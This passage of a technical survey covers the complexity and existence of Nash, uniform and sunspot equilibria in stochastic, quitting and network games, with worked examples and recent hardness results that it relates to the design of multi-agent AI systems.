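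A "no" answer is less robust, because more memory can create new equilibria. In another game by Ummels and Wojtczak, players 1 and 2 can each leave an agreed path, which takes the game to the same vertex either way. There, player 0 has to reward one of them. If player 0 remembers who left, it can reward the other, so neither leaves and player 0 wins with certainty. Without memory, player 0 can't tell which player left, so one of them always gains by leaving the path, and no stationary equilibrium gives player 0 any chance of winning.

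A trained neural network that no longer learns and sees only the current state is a stationary agent. Henzinger and Thejaswini consider this restriction absurd for a robot, which would have to repeat its action every time it returned to a location. An agent built on a language model acts on a transcript of past events. Its memory is finite, but there are about $10^{4699}$ possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody can search through the strategies one memory state at a time.

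### A small tolerance

The next change is to accept approximate equilibria, as Asadi and colleagues do for turn-based games with stationary strategies. If some exact stationary equilibrium satisfies the required bounds, their procedure produces an approximate one that satisfies them up to an error of $\varepsilon$. The problem is in FNP with an NP oracle, which means that a solution has polynomial length and that an algorithm can check it in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step. The yes-or-no version is still NP-hard.

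The main obstacle is that exact equilibria can require tiny probabilities. Asadi and colleagues describe five-player games in which some probabilities must be doubly exponentially small, on the order of $1/2^{2^n}$. Writing out such a probability takes 1,024 binary digits after the point for $n = 10$ and about a trillion for $n = 40$. They avoid these long expansions by using floating-point numbers, which store the exponent separately, so an exponent of 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits. Rounding the probabilities to this format can destroy an exact equilibrium, but it changes the payoffs so little that an approximate equilibrium remains.

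Henzinger and Thejaswini drop the limit on memory and let agents move simultaneously, but require that the game is certain to end. Let $N$ be the number of vertices at which play continues and $p$ the smallest transition probability. The chance that the game lasts more than $kN$ steps is then at most

$$\left(1-p^N\right)^k.$$

The agents' actions in the distant future therefore hardly matter, and beyond a certain step the algorithm can treat the agents as memoryless. The bound on that step can be large. It is about 68,000 for ten vertices, a smallest probability of 1/2, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01.

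For the steps before that, the algorithm keeps only each agent's expected payoff and the most that agent could get by deviating. It divides the possible values into a fine grid and works backwards one step at a time, recording which cells the agents' strategies can produce. It outputs "yes" if it finds a cell in which the payoffs satisfy the bounds and no agent could gain much by deviating. The running time is exponential in the size of the game, but only polynomial in the number of digits of $\varepsilon$. The problem is PSPACE-hard even when agents take turns, so a fast algorithm is unlikely. For simultaneous-move games that may go on forever, Henzinger and Thejaswini leave open whether the approximate problem is decidable.

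A "yes" from this algorithm means that there is an approximate equilibrium whose payoffs miss the bounds by at most $\varepsilon$, and a "no" means that no exact equilibrium satisfies the bounds. If there is an approximate equilibrium but no exact one, either answer is acceptable. This leeway makes the problem decidable. Suppose the machine in the ten-player game halts after a million steps. The game almost never lasts that long, so the players can simulate the machine correctly, player 0 wins with a probability extremely close to 1, and nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. The algorithm may then answer "yes" although the exact answer is "no", so it doesn't have to determine whether the machine halts.

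Both results hold against deviators with unlimited memory, so an agent that remembers more than expected still can't gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. But this gain is an average over the whole game. An agent may be able to gain a great deal by deviating after some very unlikely series of events, and if those events occur, the $\varepsilon$ bound doesn't limit what it can gain from then on.

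Whether AI agents would pass up small gains depends on how they look for them. Suppose an agent wins half its games and tries a strategy that wins 0.1 percentage points more often. It needs about two million games with each strategy before the difference reaches two standard errors. An agent that can calculate the gain from a model of the game needs no trials.

### Attitudes to risk

So far the agents have maximised their average payoff. In 2025, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, in *Finding Equilibria*, asked what changes in turn-based games if agents care about risk. A standard way to model this is the entropic risk measure, which assigns to an uncertain payoff $X$ the value

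$$M_\rho[X] = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\rho X}\right].$$

A positive $\rho$ gives extra weight to bad payoffs and a negative $\rho$ to good ones. A fair coin toss between +1 and −1 is worth 0 on average, but an agent with $\rho = 1$ values it at −0.43, one with $\rho = 5$ at −0.86, and one with $\rho = -1$ at +0.43. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the measure approaches the ordinary average. As $\rho$ approaches $+\infty$, the value approaches the worst payoff that has any chance of occurring, here −1, and as $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$, it approaches the best, here +1. Brice and colleagues call agents at these two limits extreme pessimists and extreme optimists.

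Their example has three players, here called A, B and C. A can stop the game or pass the move to B, who can stop it or pass the move to C. If either stops, everyone gets 0. If C gets to move, C receives 1 and chooses which of A and B wins 1 and which loses 1.

If all three maximise their average payoff, there is an equilibrium in which A and B pass and C tosses a fair coin. A and B each get 0 on average by passing, the same as by stopping, so neither gains by stopping. C has to randomise, because otherwise the player who was going to lose would stop.

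If A and B are extreme pessimists, this is no longer an equilibrium. They value passing at −1 and stopping at 0, so in every equilibrium one of them stops and C gets nothing. The equilibrium also fails if one of them is only slightly averse to risk and the other is neutral or averse. C can't find odds that satisfy both, because a risk-averse player needs to win more than half the time and the other needs to win at least half the time.

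Extreme optimists behave in the opposite way. Suppose A passes, B stops, and C would toss a coin if given the chance. This is an equilibrium if B is a pessimist, but an optimistic B would pass too, because a payoff of 1 is possible.

For entropic risk in general, the constrained existence problem is undecidable because setting every $\rho$ to 0 gives ordinary expected payoffs, for which Ummels and Wojtczak had already proved undecidability. This argument does not settle the case where every agent is at least slightly averse or attracted to risk.

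The problem is NP-complete for any mixture of extreme optimists and pessimists, with no restriction on memory or the number of players. These agents care only about which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so the undecidability proof, which depends on exact probabilities, doesn't apply to them.

The proof of NP membership bounds the memory an equilibrium needs. Each player needs at least one possible course of play that ends with exactly the payoff it expects, and from which it can't profitably deviate. The players only have to remember whose course of play they are still following, where they were last, and whether anyone has deviated. With $n$ vertices and $p$ players, $3np - 2n + p + 1$ memory states are enough, or 656 for 50 vertices and five players. Henzinger and Thejaswini extend NP-completeness to games with simultaneous moves that are certain to end.

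Some equilibria can still be impossible when players toss their coins in private. Brice and colleagues describe two pessimists going round a loop. Whoever leaves the loop gets 1 and the other gets 2, so each would rather the other left. With private tosses, no equilibrium gives each player some chance of being the one who leaves, because a player who is supposed to toss a coin can always stay and claim that the toss came out that way. A public random event at the start makes such an equilibrium possible.

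If all agents are extreme optimists, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. An optimist deviates as soon as play has any chance of reaching a vertex from which it could get more than it expects. An algorithm can therefore find the vertices that play must avoid, delete the moves that lead to them, and repeat until nothing changes. With $m$ arrows in the graph and $p$ players, this takes on the order of $pm^2$ steps. Pessimists are harder because a single unavoidable bad outcome makes every deviation pointless, and the problem is NP-hard even if all agents are pessimists.

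Brice and colleagues suggest that safety-critical controllers resemble pessimists, and that attackers who can try repeatedly resemble optimists. But developers usually train AI agents to maximise an average, and Henzinger and Thejaswini concede that the extreme measures are a strong idealisation. The measures also stop distinguishing between courses of action in a noisy environment. If every course of action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome, an extreme pessimist is indifferent between them all, so any behaviour counts as an equilibrium for it. The same risk would barely affect an agent with $\rho = 5$.

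These equilibria still hold if an agent has extra memory, because their definition already allows deviators to use the whole history. But they may fail if an agent turns out to weigh probabilities, because it may refuse a gamble that an optimist would accept or take one that a pessimist would avoid.

### A fixed last step

*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) studies games that stop after a known number of steps, $F$. Each agent gets 1 if play visits one of its goal states in time and 0 otherwise. These games always have an equilibrium, and backward induction finds one in exponential time by solving the last step first and working backward. The constrained existence problem is also decidable, because there are finitely many histories and so a strategy is a finite list of probabilities. That list can be very long, since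 a game with ten states and 20 steps can have about $10^{19}$ full histories.

Rajasekaran and Vardi study how hard it is to check whether a given set of finite-memory strategies, one for each agent, forms a Nash equilibrium. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so checking takes exponential time in the worst case, as does constructing an equilibrium by backward induction. The lower bound for checking relies on no unproved assumption.

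One reason is that each agent multiplies the number of combinations to consider by its number of memory states. With 20 game states, 1,000 steps and two agents that have ten memory states each, there are two million combinations, which a computer can handle easily. With ten such agents there are $2 \times 10^{14}$. The number $F$ can also be enormous, since a trillion takes only thirteen digits to write.

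Subgame perfect equilibrium is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, but it turns out to be easier to check. It requires the agents' strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that arise only by mistake. Rajasekaran and Vardi show that checking this is in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe to be smaller than EXPTIME. If a proposal fails, there is some history after which an agent gains by changing a single action, so it is enough to look for one such history. This test doesn't work for a Nash equilibrium, which may contain such flaws after histories that play never reaches. Ruling out a profitable deviation there requires working out an agent's best complete alternative from the start.

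As before, the proof that checking is hard depends on tiny gains. A group of agents simulates a computer, with each agent storing one memory cell. Another agent chooses at the start between a safe option, which wins with probability $1 - 0.25^{F-1}$, and running the computer. If the computation can succeed, running it wins with certainty. Otherwise, running it wins with probability at most $1 - 0.5^{F-1}$. The proposal that this agent takes the safe option is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the computation can't succeed. With $F = 100$, the agent can gain less than $10^{-59}$ by deviating. A check with any realistic tolerance would always accept the proposal, so the proof doesn't show how hard approximate checking is.

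The check allows deviators to remember the whole history, so a strategy profile that passes it remains an equilibrium even if an agent has more memory than its proposed strategy uses. AI agents often work under a limit on steps or running time, so a fixed last step is a plausible assumption. But if the agents know the limit, it can remove the equilibrium that the designer wanted. In the resource game, a known last step, however distant, makes restraint unravel just as a planned final grab does, and each agent gets 1 instead of 10.

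## Games without discounting and the question of whether an equilibrium exists

Fink's proof that every discounted game has an equilibrium relies on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 100 carries less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a small change in the agents' strategies changes their payoffs only slightly. Agents that care about the indefinite long run have no such cut-off, so a tiny change in their behaviour can determine whether something ever happens.

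Fink's argument fails without discounting because payoffs can jump when strategies change only slightly, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't allow such jumps. Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games*. In a quitting game, each player chooses at every step whether to continue or quit. The first quit ends the game, and the payoffs depend on who quit at that step. In this example, everyone gets 0 if nobody ever quits. Suppose each player quits with probability $1/k$ at every step. However large $k$ is, someone eventually quits, and when $k$ is large it is almost always one player alone, with equal odds for each. As $k$ grows, the strategies approach "never quit" and the payoffs approach the average over the possible lone quitters. At the limit, however, nobody quits and the payoffs are 0.

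### One equilibrium for all patient agents

A uniform approximate equilibrium is a single set of strategies that remains an approximate equilibrium for all sufficiently patient agents. In *Uniform Equilibrium*, Solan requires that no agent can raise its average payoff per step by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy alone. This must hold for every discount factor close enough to 1 and for every large enough fixed number of steps. In all these cases, each agent's average payoff must also stay within $\varepsilon$ of the same fixed amount.

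Permanent restraint in the resource game meets this definition. If the game has a known last step $n$, the best deviation is to grab at that step, which gains 2 in total, or $2/n$ per step. A known last step therefore rules out restraint as an exact equilibrium, but in games of at least 200 steps, no player can gain more than 0.01 per step by deviating.

A uniform equilibrium is useful to a designer who doesn't know exactly how patient the agents are. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) considers every way of weighting payoffs in which later steps never count for more than earlier ones. If a finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for any tolerance, some finite list of strategy profiles contains an approximate equilibrium for each of these weightings. Each profile on the list is an approximate equilibrium for a neighbourhood of weightings, so small errors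 about the agents' patience do little harm.

### A game in which the players must take turns

In 1997 Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze studied a quitting game with these payoffs:

| Who quits | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
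| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the players arranged in a circle, a lone quitter gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the previous player gets 0. So each player hopes the one before them quits.

Flesch and his co-authors proved that this game has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one for small $\varepsilon$. The exact case is easy to check. If nobody quits, everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting at once. If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and 0 by letting player 2 quit, so player 1 quits immediately. Player 2 then does better by waiting, which gives it 3. The other cases with one or two quitters work the same way.

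That leaves the case where all three quit with positive probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ at each step. Player 1 gets $1-p_3$ by quitting at once. If it never quits, it gets

$$\frac{3p_3(1-p_2)+p_2p_3}{p_2+p_3-p_2p_3}.$$

Quitting is at least as good only if

$$p_2 \ge p_3\cdot\frac{2+p_3}{1+p_3^2}.$$

The fraction is always greater than 1, so player 1 is willing to quit only if $p_2 > p_3$. By the same reasoning, player 2 needs $p_3 > p_1$ and player 3 needs $p_1 > p_2$. No numbers satisfy all three inequalities.

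The players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first step, player 2 does so at the second and player 3 at the third, and they repeat this until someone quits. The expected payoffs $g$ satisfy

$$g=\tfrac12(1,3,0)+\tfrac14(0,1,3)+\tfrac18(3,0,1)+\tfrac18 g,$$

which gives $g=(1,2,1)$. If player 1 lets its turn pass, the expected payoffs become $(1,1,2)$. Player 1 therefore gets 1 whether it quits or waits. Player 2 would get 1/2 by quitting at the first step and gets 2 by waiting, while player 3 gets 1 either way. The later steps are the same with the players' roles rotated, so nobody gains by deviating.

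Solan gives a geometric explanation for the rotation, which he credits to Nicolas Vieille. The payoffs add up to 4 when one player quits alone but to at most 2 when several quit together. The average payoffs can therefore add up to 4 only if at most one player has a chance of quitting at any step. That player randomises only if waiting is worth exactly 1 to it, the same as quitting. During player 1's turn, its own expected payoff stays at 1, player 2's falls from 2 and player 3's rises from 1. Once player 1's total probability of quitting reaches 1/2, player 2's expected payoff has fallen to 1, and player 2 is ready to take over. If player 1 had quit with probability 0.6, player 2's expected payoff afterwards would be only 0.5, and it would rather quit than continue. The order of the turns and the total probability are fixed, but player 1 can spread its turn over two steps, with a probability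 of about 0.29 at each.

With discounting, Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium in this game too. If the players receive the payoffs in the table at every step from the quit onwards, and $\gamma = 0.99$, then in one equilibrium each player quits with probability about 0.0096 per step and has an expected payoff of about 0.99. Without discounting, the same strategies give each player about 1.33, but any one of them could get about 1.50 by never quitting, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the quitting probability shrinks to 0, and in the limit nobody quits, which is not an equilibrium.

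### From two players to many

Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently long or patient versions of the game. Stationary strategies are enough in Shapley's discounted games, but not in these undiscounted games. Neyman gives the example of the Big Match, a 1957 game in which near-optimal play has to depend on the history. In 2000 Vieille proved that all finite two-player games, including those that are not zero-sum, have a uniform equilibrium payoff.

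In 1999, Solan proved existence for three-player absorbing games, which have at most one state that play can leave. Three-player quitting games are the simplest of these. His proof takes discounted stationary equilibria, in a slightly modified game where necessary, and lets the discount factor approach 1. If someone still quits in the limit, the limit is itself almost an equilibrium. If nobody does, the discounted equilibria still determine how likely each player is to quit first. In the example above, all three are equally likely, so each gets 4/3 on average. Since this is at least the 1 that each gets by quitting alone, a cyclic equilibrium is possible.

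This method doesn't extend to four players. *Quitting Games* (Solan and Vieille, 2001) introduced quitting games and includes a four-player game whose simplest equilibrium is a cycle of two steps. *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (Solan and Solan, 2018) describes a four-player game that has approximate equilibria, but for small $\varepsilon$ none of them is stationary, and each has a step at which two or more players might quit.

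Solan and Vieille also found a different method, which works if a lone quitter gets 1 and nobody gets more than 1 by quitting jointly. Working backwards, the payoffs players expect from tomorrow on define a one-round game today, and that game's equilibrium payoffs are what they expect from today on. Solan and Vieille find an infinite sequence of these one-round games in which someone quits with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in every round. A player may be able to gain slightly by deviating in each round, but the proof shows that either these gains don't add up to a large one or the original game has a stationary approximate equilibrium.

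It is still unknown whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Neyman described the problem as open in July 2026, and no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared by early December. For quitting games, the question is open only for four or more players. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (6 November 2026), Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz prove existence for every three-player stopping game, a wider class in which the payoffs from stopping can change randomly over time. They do not know whether the result holds for more players.

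### Unknown is not the same as undecidable

The open problem is whether every game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, and one proof or one counterexample would settle it. Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions, which here would ask of each game whether it has such a payoff. If every game has one, this family is decidable, because an algorithm that always outputs "yes" is correct.

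Even if an equilibrium always exists, the constrained existence problem could still be undecidable, as it is for the turn-based games of Ummels and Wojtczak, which always have one. Brice notes that it is also undecidable for subgame perfect equilibria. Proving existence would therefore not give a designer a way to test for an acceptable equilibrium.

If the answer is no, some games have no uniform equilibrium payoff, and whether an algorithm can recognise them would be a new question. For games in which players can quit at any instant instead of at separate steps, Simon and colleagues cite a 2005 example with three players that has no approximate equilibrium, although its payoffs never change.

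### How a public random signal helps

Suppose at every step all players see the same random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of everything that happened before. The number does not affect the payoffs, but the players can use it to coordinate. Economists call an equilibrium of this extended game a sunspot equilibrium. Solan and Solan proved that every quitting game, with any number of players, has an approximate sunspot equilibrium.

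Their proof uses a problem from linear algebra. First shift each player's payoffs so that it gets 0 when it quits alone, and set aside certain players who can safely leave the quitting to others. Let $r^i$ be the list of payoffs when player $i$ quits alone, and let $q$ be any list of payoffs for the case where the game goes on. The task is to find probabilities $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_n$ that add up to 1, such that the average payoffs

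$$w=z_0q+\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i r^i$$

satisfy $w_i\ge 0$ for every player, with $w_i=0$ whenever $z_i>0$. In game terms, nobody expects less than it would get by quitting alone, and only players who are indifferent ever quit. If there is a solution for every $q$, the matrix with columns $r^i$ is a Q-matrix.

If the matrix is not a Q-matrix, the game has an approximate equilibrium without any signal. If the matrix is a Q-matrix, Solan and Solan construct a sunspot equilibrium in which at most one player might quit at each step, and the signals determine which player that is and the probability that they quit.

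The matrix in the three-player example is a Q-matrix because its determinant, 7, is positive. This test works for three players with this pattern of gains and losses. If the payoff of 3 were 1.5 instead, the determinant would be −0.875, and the game would then have a stationary equilibrium in which each player quits with probability about 0.22 at each step.

Private coin tosses can't always replace the public signal. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that independent players cannot ensure that exactly one of them quits at a given step, with each equally likely to be the one, because there is always some chance that two quit or none does. A public signal can pick one player, but that player must still be willing to quit. If the signal in the three-player game were equally likely to pick each player at every step, the chosen player would get 1 by quitting and 3/2 on average by always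 waiting, so it would wait. The choice must therefore also depend on earlier signals.

*Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive General Quitting Games* (Solan and Solan, 2019) extends the result to players who have several ways of continuing, provided no payoff is negative and everyone gets 0 until somebody quits. If at least two players have such a choice, these games also have a uniform equilibrium without an outside signal. Two players can generate a public coin toss by each randomly picking one of two ways to continue, with the result determined by whether their picks match. As long as one of them picks each way with equal probability, the other can't bias the result. *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games* (Munk and Solan) proves that sunspot equilibria exist in two more classes of absorbing games.

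Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform correlated equilibrium, in which a device privately recommends an action to each player at every step and nobody gains more than a small amount by disobeying. The device doesn't observe the play, so it draws a recommendation for every possible history, and the players follow the one that matches what has happened. At the next step it reveals its previous recommendations to everyone, so the players detect any disobedience immediately and can punish it. For absorbing games, Solan and Vohra showed that one private signal to each player before the start is enough.

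The environment can also supply the randomness. Simon and colleagues prove that a stopping game with any number of players has an approximate equilibrium if the players keep observing enough shared random events. One coin toss per step is enough, whether the coin is fair or lands heads a third of the time. A coin whose chance of heads halves at every step is not enough, because it eventually lands tails almost every time and the players have nothing left to coordinate on. An ordinary quitting game has no shared random events, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but adding a public coin toss at each step guarantees an approximate equilibrium.

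## One-round games with many agents: satisfying most of them approximately

Nash proved that every finite one-round game has an equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that this is PPAD-complete for three or more players, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is still PPAD-complete when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks like one over a polynomial in the size of the game.

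A designer with a thousand agents might settle for less, namely a fixed tolerance that most of the agents meet, but not necessarily all.

### Leaving some agents dissatisfied

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein made this weaker promise precise in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). Payoffs are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. In a weak approximate equilibrium with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and permitted share $\eta$, at most a fraction $\eta$ of the players can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing their strategy alone. With 1,000 agents, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, at least 950 agents must earn within 0.1 of what their best reply would earn, and there is no such requirement for the other 50.

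How hard this is depends partly on whether the input is a full payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, or a shorter description. In a graphical game, each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. If each agent has two actions and three neighbours, 16 numbers per agent are enough to specify the payoffs. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

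Arieli and Babichenko showed in 2017 that for a fixed number of actions and fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, some weak approximate equilibrium uses only probabilities from a fixed grid, however many players there are. If each of $p$ players has two actions and the grid has eleven points, there are $11^p$ candidates, roughly the 3.5th power of the $2^p$ joint actions in the table. Trying them all therefore takes polynomial time in the size of the table, but is infeasible for 1,000 agents on a network.

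### A circuit with an undecided value

To show that network games are hard, researchers translate circuits into games. A convenient starting point is Pure-Circuit, a problem that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). Each node of the circuit takes the value 0, 1 or $\bot$, which stands for "undecided". There are two types of gate:

| Gate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
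| **NAND** (two inputs, one output) | Both 1 | 0 |
| | At least one 0 | 1 |
| | Anything else | Any value |
| **PURIFY** (one input, two outputs) | 0 | Both 0 |
| | 1 | Both 1 |
| | $\bot$ | At least one is 0 or 1 |

The task is to give every node a value so that all gates are satisfied. Every node is the output of exactly one gate, so every circuit contains a loop, and one cannot find the values by working forwards from the inputs.

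The smallest circuit has three nodes. A NAND gate takes $u$ and $v$ and outputs $w$, and a PURIFY gate takes $w$ and outputs $u$ and $v$. If $w$ is 1, PURIFY makes $u$ and $v$ both 1, so NAND requires $w$ to be 0. If $w$ is 0, PURIFY makes them both 0, so NAND requires $w$ to be 1. So $w$ must be $\bot$, and PURIFY then requires at least one of $u$ and $v$ to be 0 or 1. Neither can be 0, since NAND would make $w$ equal to 1, and they can't both be 1, since NAND would make $w$ equal to 0. So one of them is 1 and the other is $\bot$, which gives two valid assignments out of 27.

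*Pure-Circuit* proves that finding such an assignment is PPAD-complete for large circuits.

### How incentives imitate a gate

A game can simulate this circuit with one agent per node. Each agent plays 0 or 1. A node's value is the action its agent always plays, or $\bot$ if the agent randomises.

For the NAND gate, let agent $w$ earn 1 for playing 0 when $u$ and $v$ both play 1, and for playing 1 in every other case. Then $w$'s best reply is 0 if $u$ and $v$ both always play 1, and 1 if either always plays 0, as the gate requires.

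For the PURIFY gate, let $p$ be the probability that $w$ plays 1. Agent $u$ earns 1 for matching a 1 and 1/2 for matching a 0, so it prefers to play 1 when $p$ is above 1/3. Agent $v$ earns 1/2 for matching a 1 and 1 for matching a 0, so it prefers to play 1 only when $p$ is above 2/3. No value of $p$ makes both agents indifferent, so at least one of them plays a definite action.

This three-agent game has exactly one equilibrium. Agent $w$ plays 1 with probability 2/3, $u$ always plays 1, and $v$ plays 1 with probability 1/2. Agent $v$ is indifferent because $p = 2/3$, and $w$ is indifferent because $u$ and $v$ play 1 together with probability exactly 1/2. The corresponding values, $w=\bot$, $u=1$ and $v=\bot$, are one of the circuit's two solutions.

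The same translation works for a circuit of any size. It also works with a small fixed tolerance, such as $\varepsilon = 0.02$, if we count a node as 0 or 1 when its agent plays that action at least 90% of the time. For any $p$, at least one of PURIFY's output agents loses at least 1/4 by playing the wrong action, so it can play that action at most 8% of the time without exceeding the tolerance. The other cases have similar margins. A fast method for finding 0.02-approximate equilibria on networks would therefore solve Pure-Circuit, and with it every problem in PPAD.

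### Circuits with some broken gates

A dissatisfied agent may play anything, which can break the gate that controls it. Each gate has at most two output agents, so there are at least half as many gates as agents. If 1% of the agents are dissatisfied, at most 2% of the gates break. A weak approximate equilibrium therefore gives values that satisfy at least 98% of the gates.

Satisfying only most of the gates might be easy. If breaking 2% of the gates always cut every loop, and those gates were easy to find, one could evaluate the rest in order. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, proposed by Babichenko and co-authors in 2015, implies that no such shortcut works in general. As stated in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), the conjecture is that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a share $\delta$ of the gates of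 a Pure-Circuit instance.

The conjecture is named after the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP, which turns any NP question into a list of small constraints such that if the answer is "no", every assignment violates at least a fixed share of them. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* took the many known proofs of that theorem as a sign that a PPAD version was possible. It also named an obstacle, which is that one component of those proofs works only with discrete values, while the circuits then used for PPAD had continuous ones. Rubinstein had hoped to use the conjecture to settle the complexity of two-player games. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), he did so without the conjecture and restated it as an open problem.

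OpenAI proved the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, dated 25 September 2026. As Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, this is the stronger, original form of the conjecture, which requires a quasilinear reduction, meaning that the circuit exceeds the size of the End of the Line instance it encodes by a factor of at most a power of the logarithm of that size.

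Several results that depended on the conjecture are now PPAD-hardness results without it. For some constants $\varepsilon, \eta > 0$, finding a weak approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games, even if every agent has two actions and at most three neighbours. So exempting a small share of the agents from the equilibrium condition doesn't make the problem easy on networks. The proof also settles some questions about stationary plans in stochastic games.

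Other results concern Fisher markets, where buyers have money to spend, and at equilibrium every good sells out and each buyer gets the best bundle it can afford. Here prices play the role of the nodes. For example, a buyer with a budget of 1 first buys half a unit of good $v$, then spends the rest on good $w$, which has one unit for sale and no other buyers. If $v$ costs 1.6 per unit, the buyer has 0.2 left, so the price of $w$ is 0.2. If $v$ costs 0.2, the price of $w$ is 0.9. A high price for $v$ thus forces a low price for $w$, as in a gate that turns 1 into 0.

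Deligkas and colleagues study markets where buyers accept bundles worth slightly less than the best. A buyer content with 90% of the best value can spend a tenth of its money on anything. This spending can break gates, but only a limited share of them, so if the conjecture holds, the problem remains PPAD-hard for a small enough fixed loss. The paper also proves the converse for a broad class of markets, so any proof of this hardness there would also prove the conjecture.

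Panageas and colleagues study a market for assigning goods such as dormitory rooms, in which buyers spend equal amounts of artificial money on chances of getting each good. When each buyer assigns the goods only two values, an exact equilibrium takes polynomial time to find. With three values, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even within a small fixed tolerance. They had stated this hardness result as conditional on the conjecture.

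### Almost any tolerance, with enough players

Those results hold for small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$. A much weaker guarantee would be that at least one agent in ten is within 0.9 of its best reply, where no agent can ever gain more than 1. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues prove that even this can be hard. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ below 1, there is a fixed number of players $C$ for which finding a weak approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time, under an assumption explained below. The number of actions grows while $C$ stays the same, the input is the full payoff table, and all payoffs are 0 or 1.

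The proof turns a hard two-player game into a game with $C$ players. Each of the $C$ players chooses a list of action pairs, each containing one action for each original player. A fixed procedure goes through the lists one round at a time, starting with equal weight on each list. In each round, the current pairs and their weights define a mixed strategy for each original player. A pair's score is the average payoff of its two actions against these strategies. The procedure then removes a fixed percentage of the total weight, mostly from lists whose current pair has a low score. A player receives 1 if its list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise.

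Suppose each round removes 1% of the weight. After 528 rounds less than 0.5% is left, so the average payoff is below 0.005 whatever the players do. Now suppose that no round produces an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Then in every round, enough weight lies on pairs that score clearly below the best one that the procedure can take the full 1% from those pairs. A list of the best pair in each round would keep its full weight. If $C$ is large enough, any player that switched to this list would have an expected payoff of at least 0.995, so the average possible gain is above 0.99.

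But in a weak approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.9$, the average possible gain is at most $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.99$. Some round must therefore produce an approximate equilibrium of the original game, and an algorithm can find it by repeating the procedure.

This particular guarantee is easy to meet with 100 players or fewer. It is enough to pick a tenth of the players, fix arbitrary actions for everyone else, and use a known polynomial-time method that brings up to ten players within 0.9 of their best replies. So $C$ must exceed 100. The hard games are also enormous. If the original players have ten actions each, there are 100 pairs and $100^{528}$ lists of 528 pairs. The theorem rules out a general polynomial-time algorithm, but at such loose tolerances the hard games are far too large for any computer to store.

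### The assumption behind the time bound

The assumption, PPAD-ETH, is that solving End of the Line takes at least about $2^{n}$ steps, where $n$ is the combined description length of the two circuits and the exponent may be smaller by a constant factor and a power of $\log n$. PPAD-ETH is stronger than the assumption that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals per clause, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments, with a computer-checked proof.

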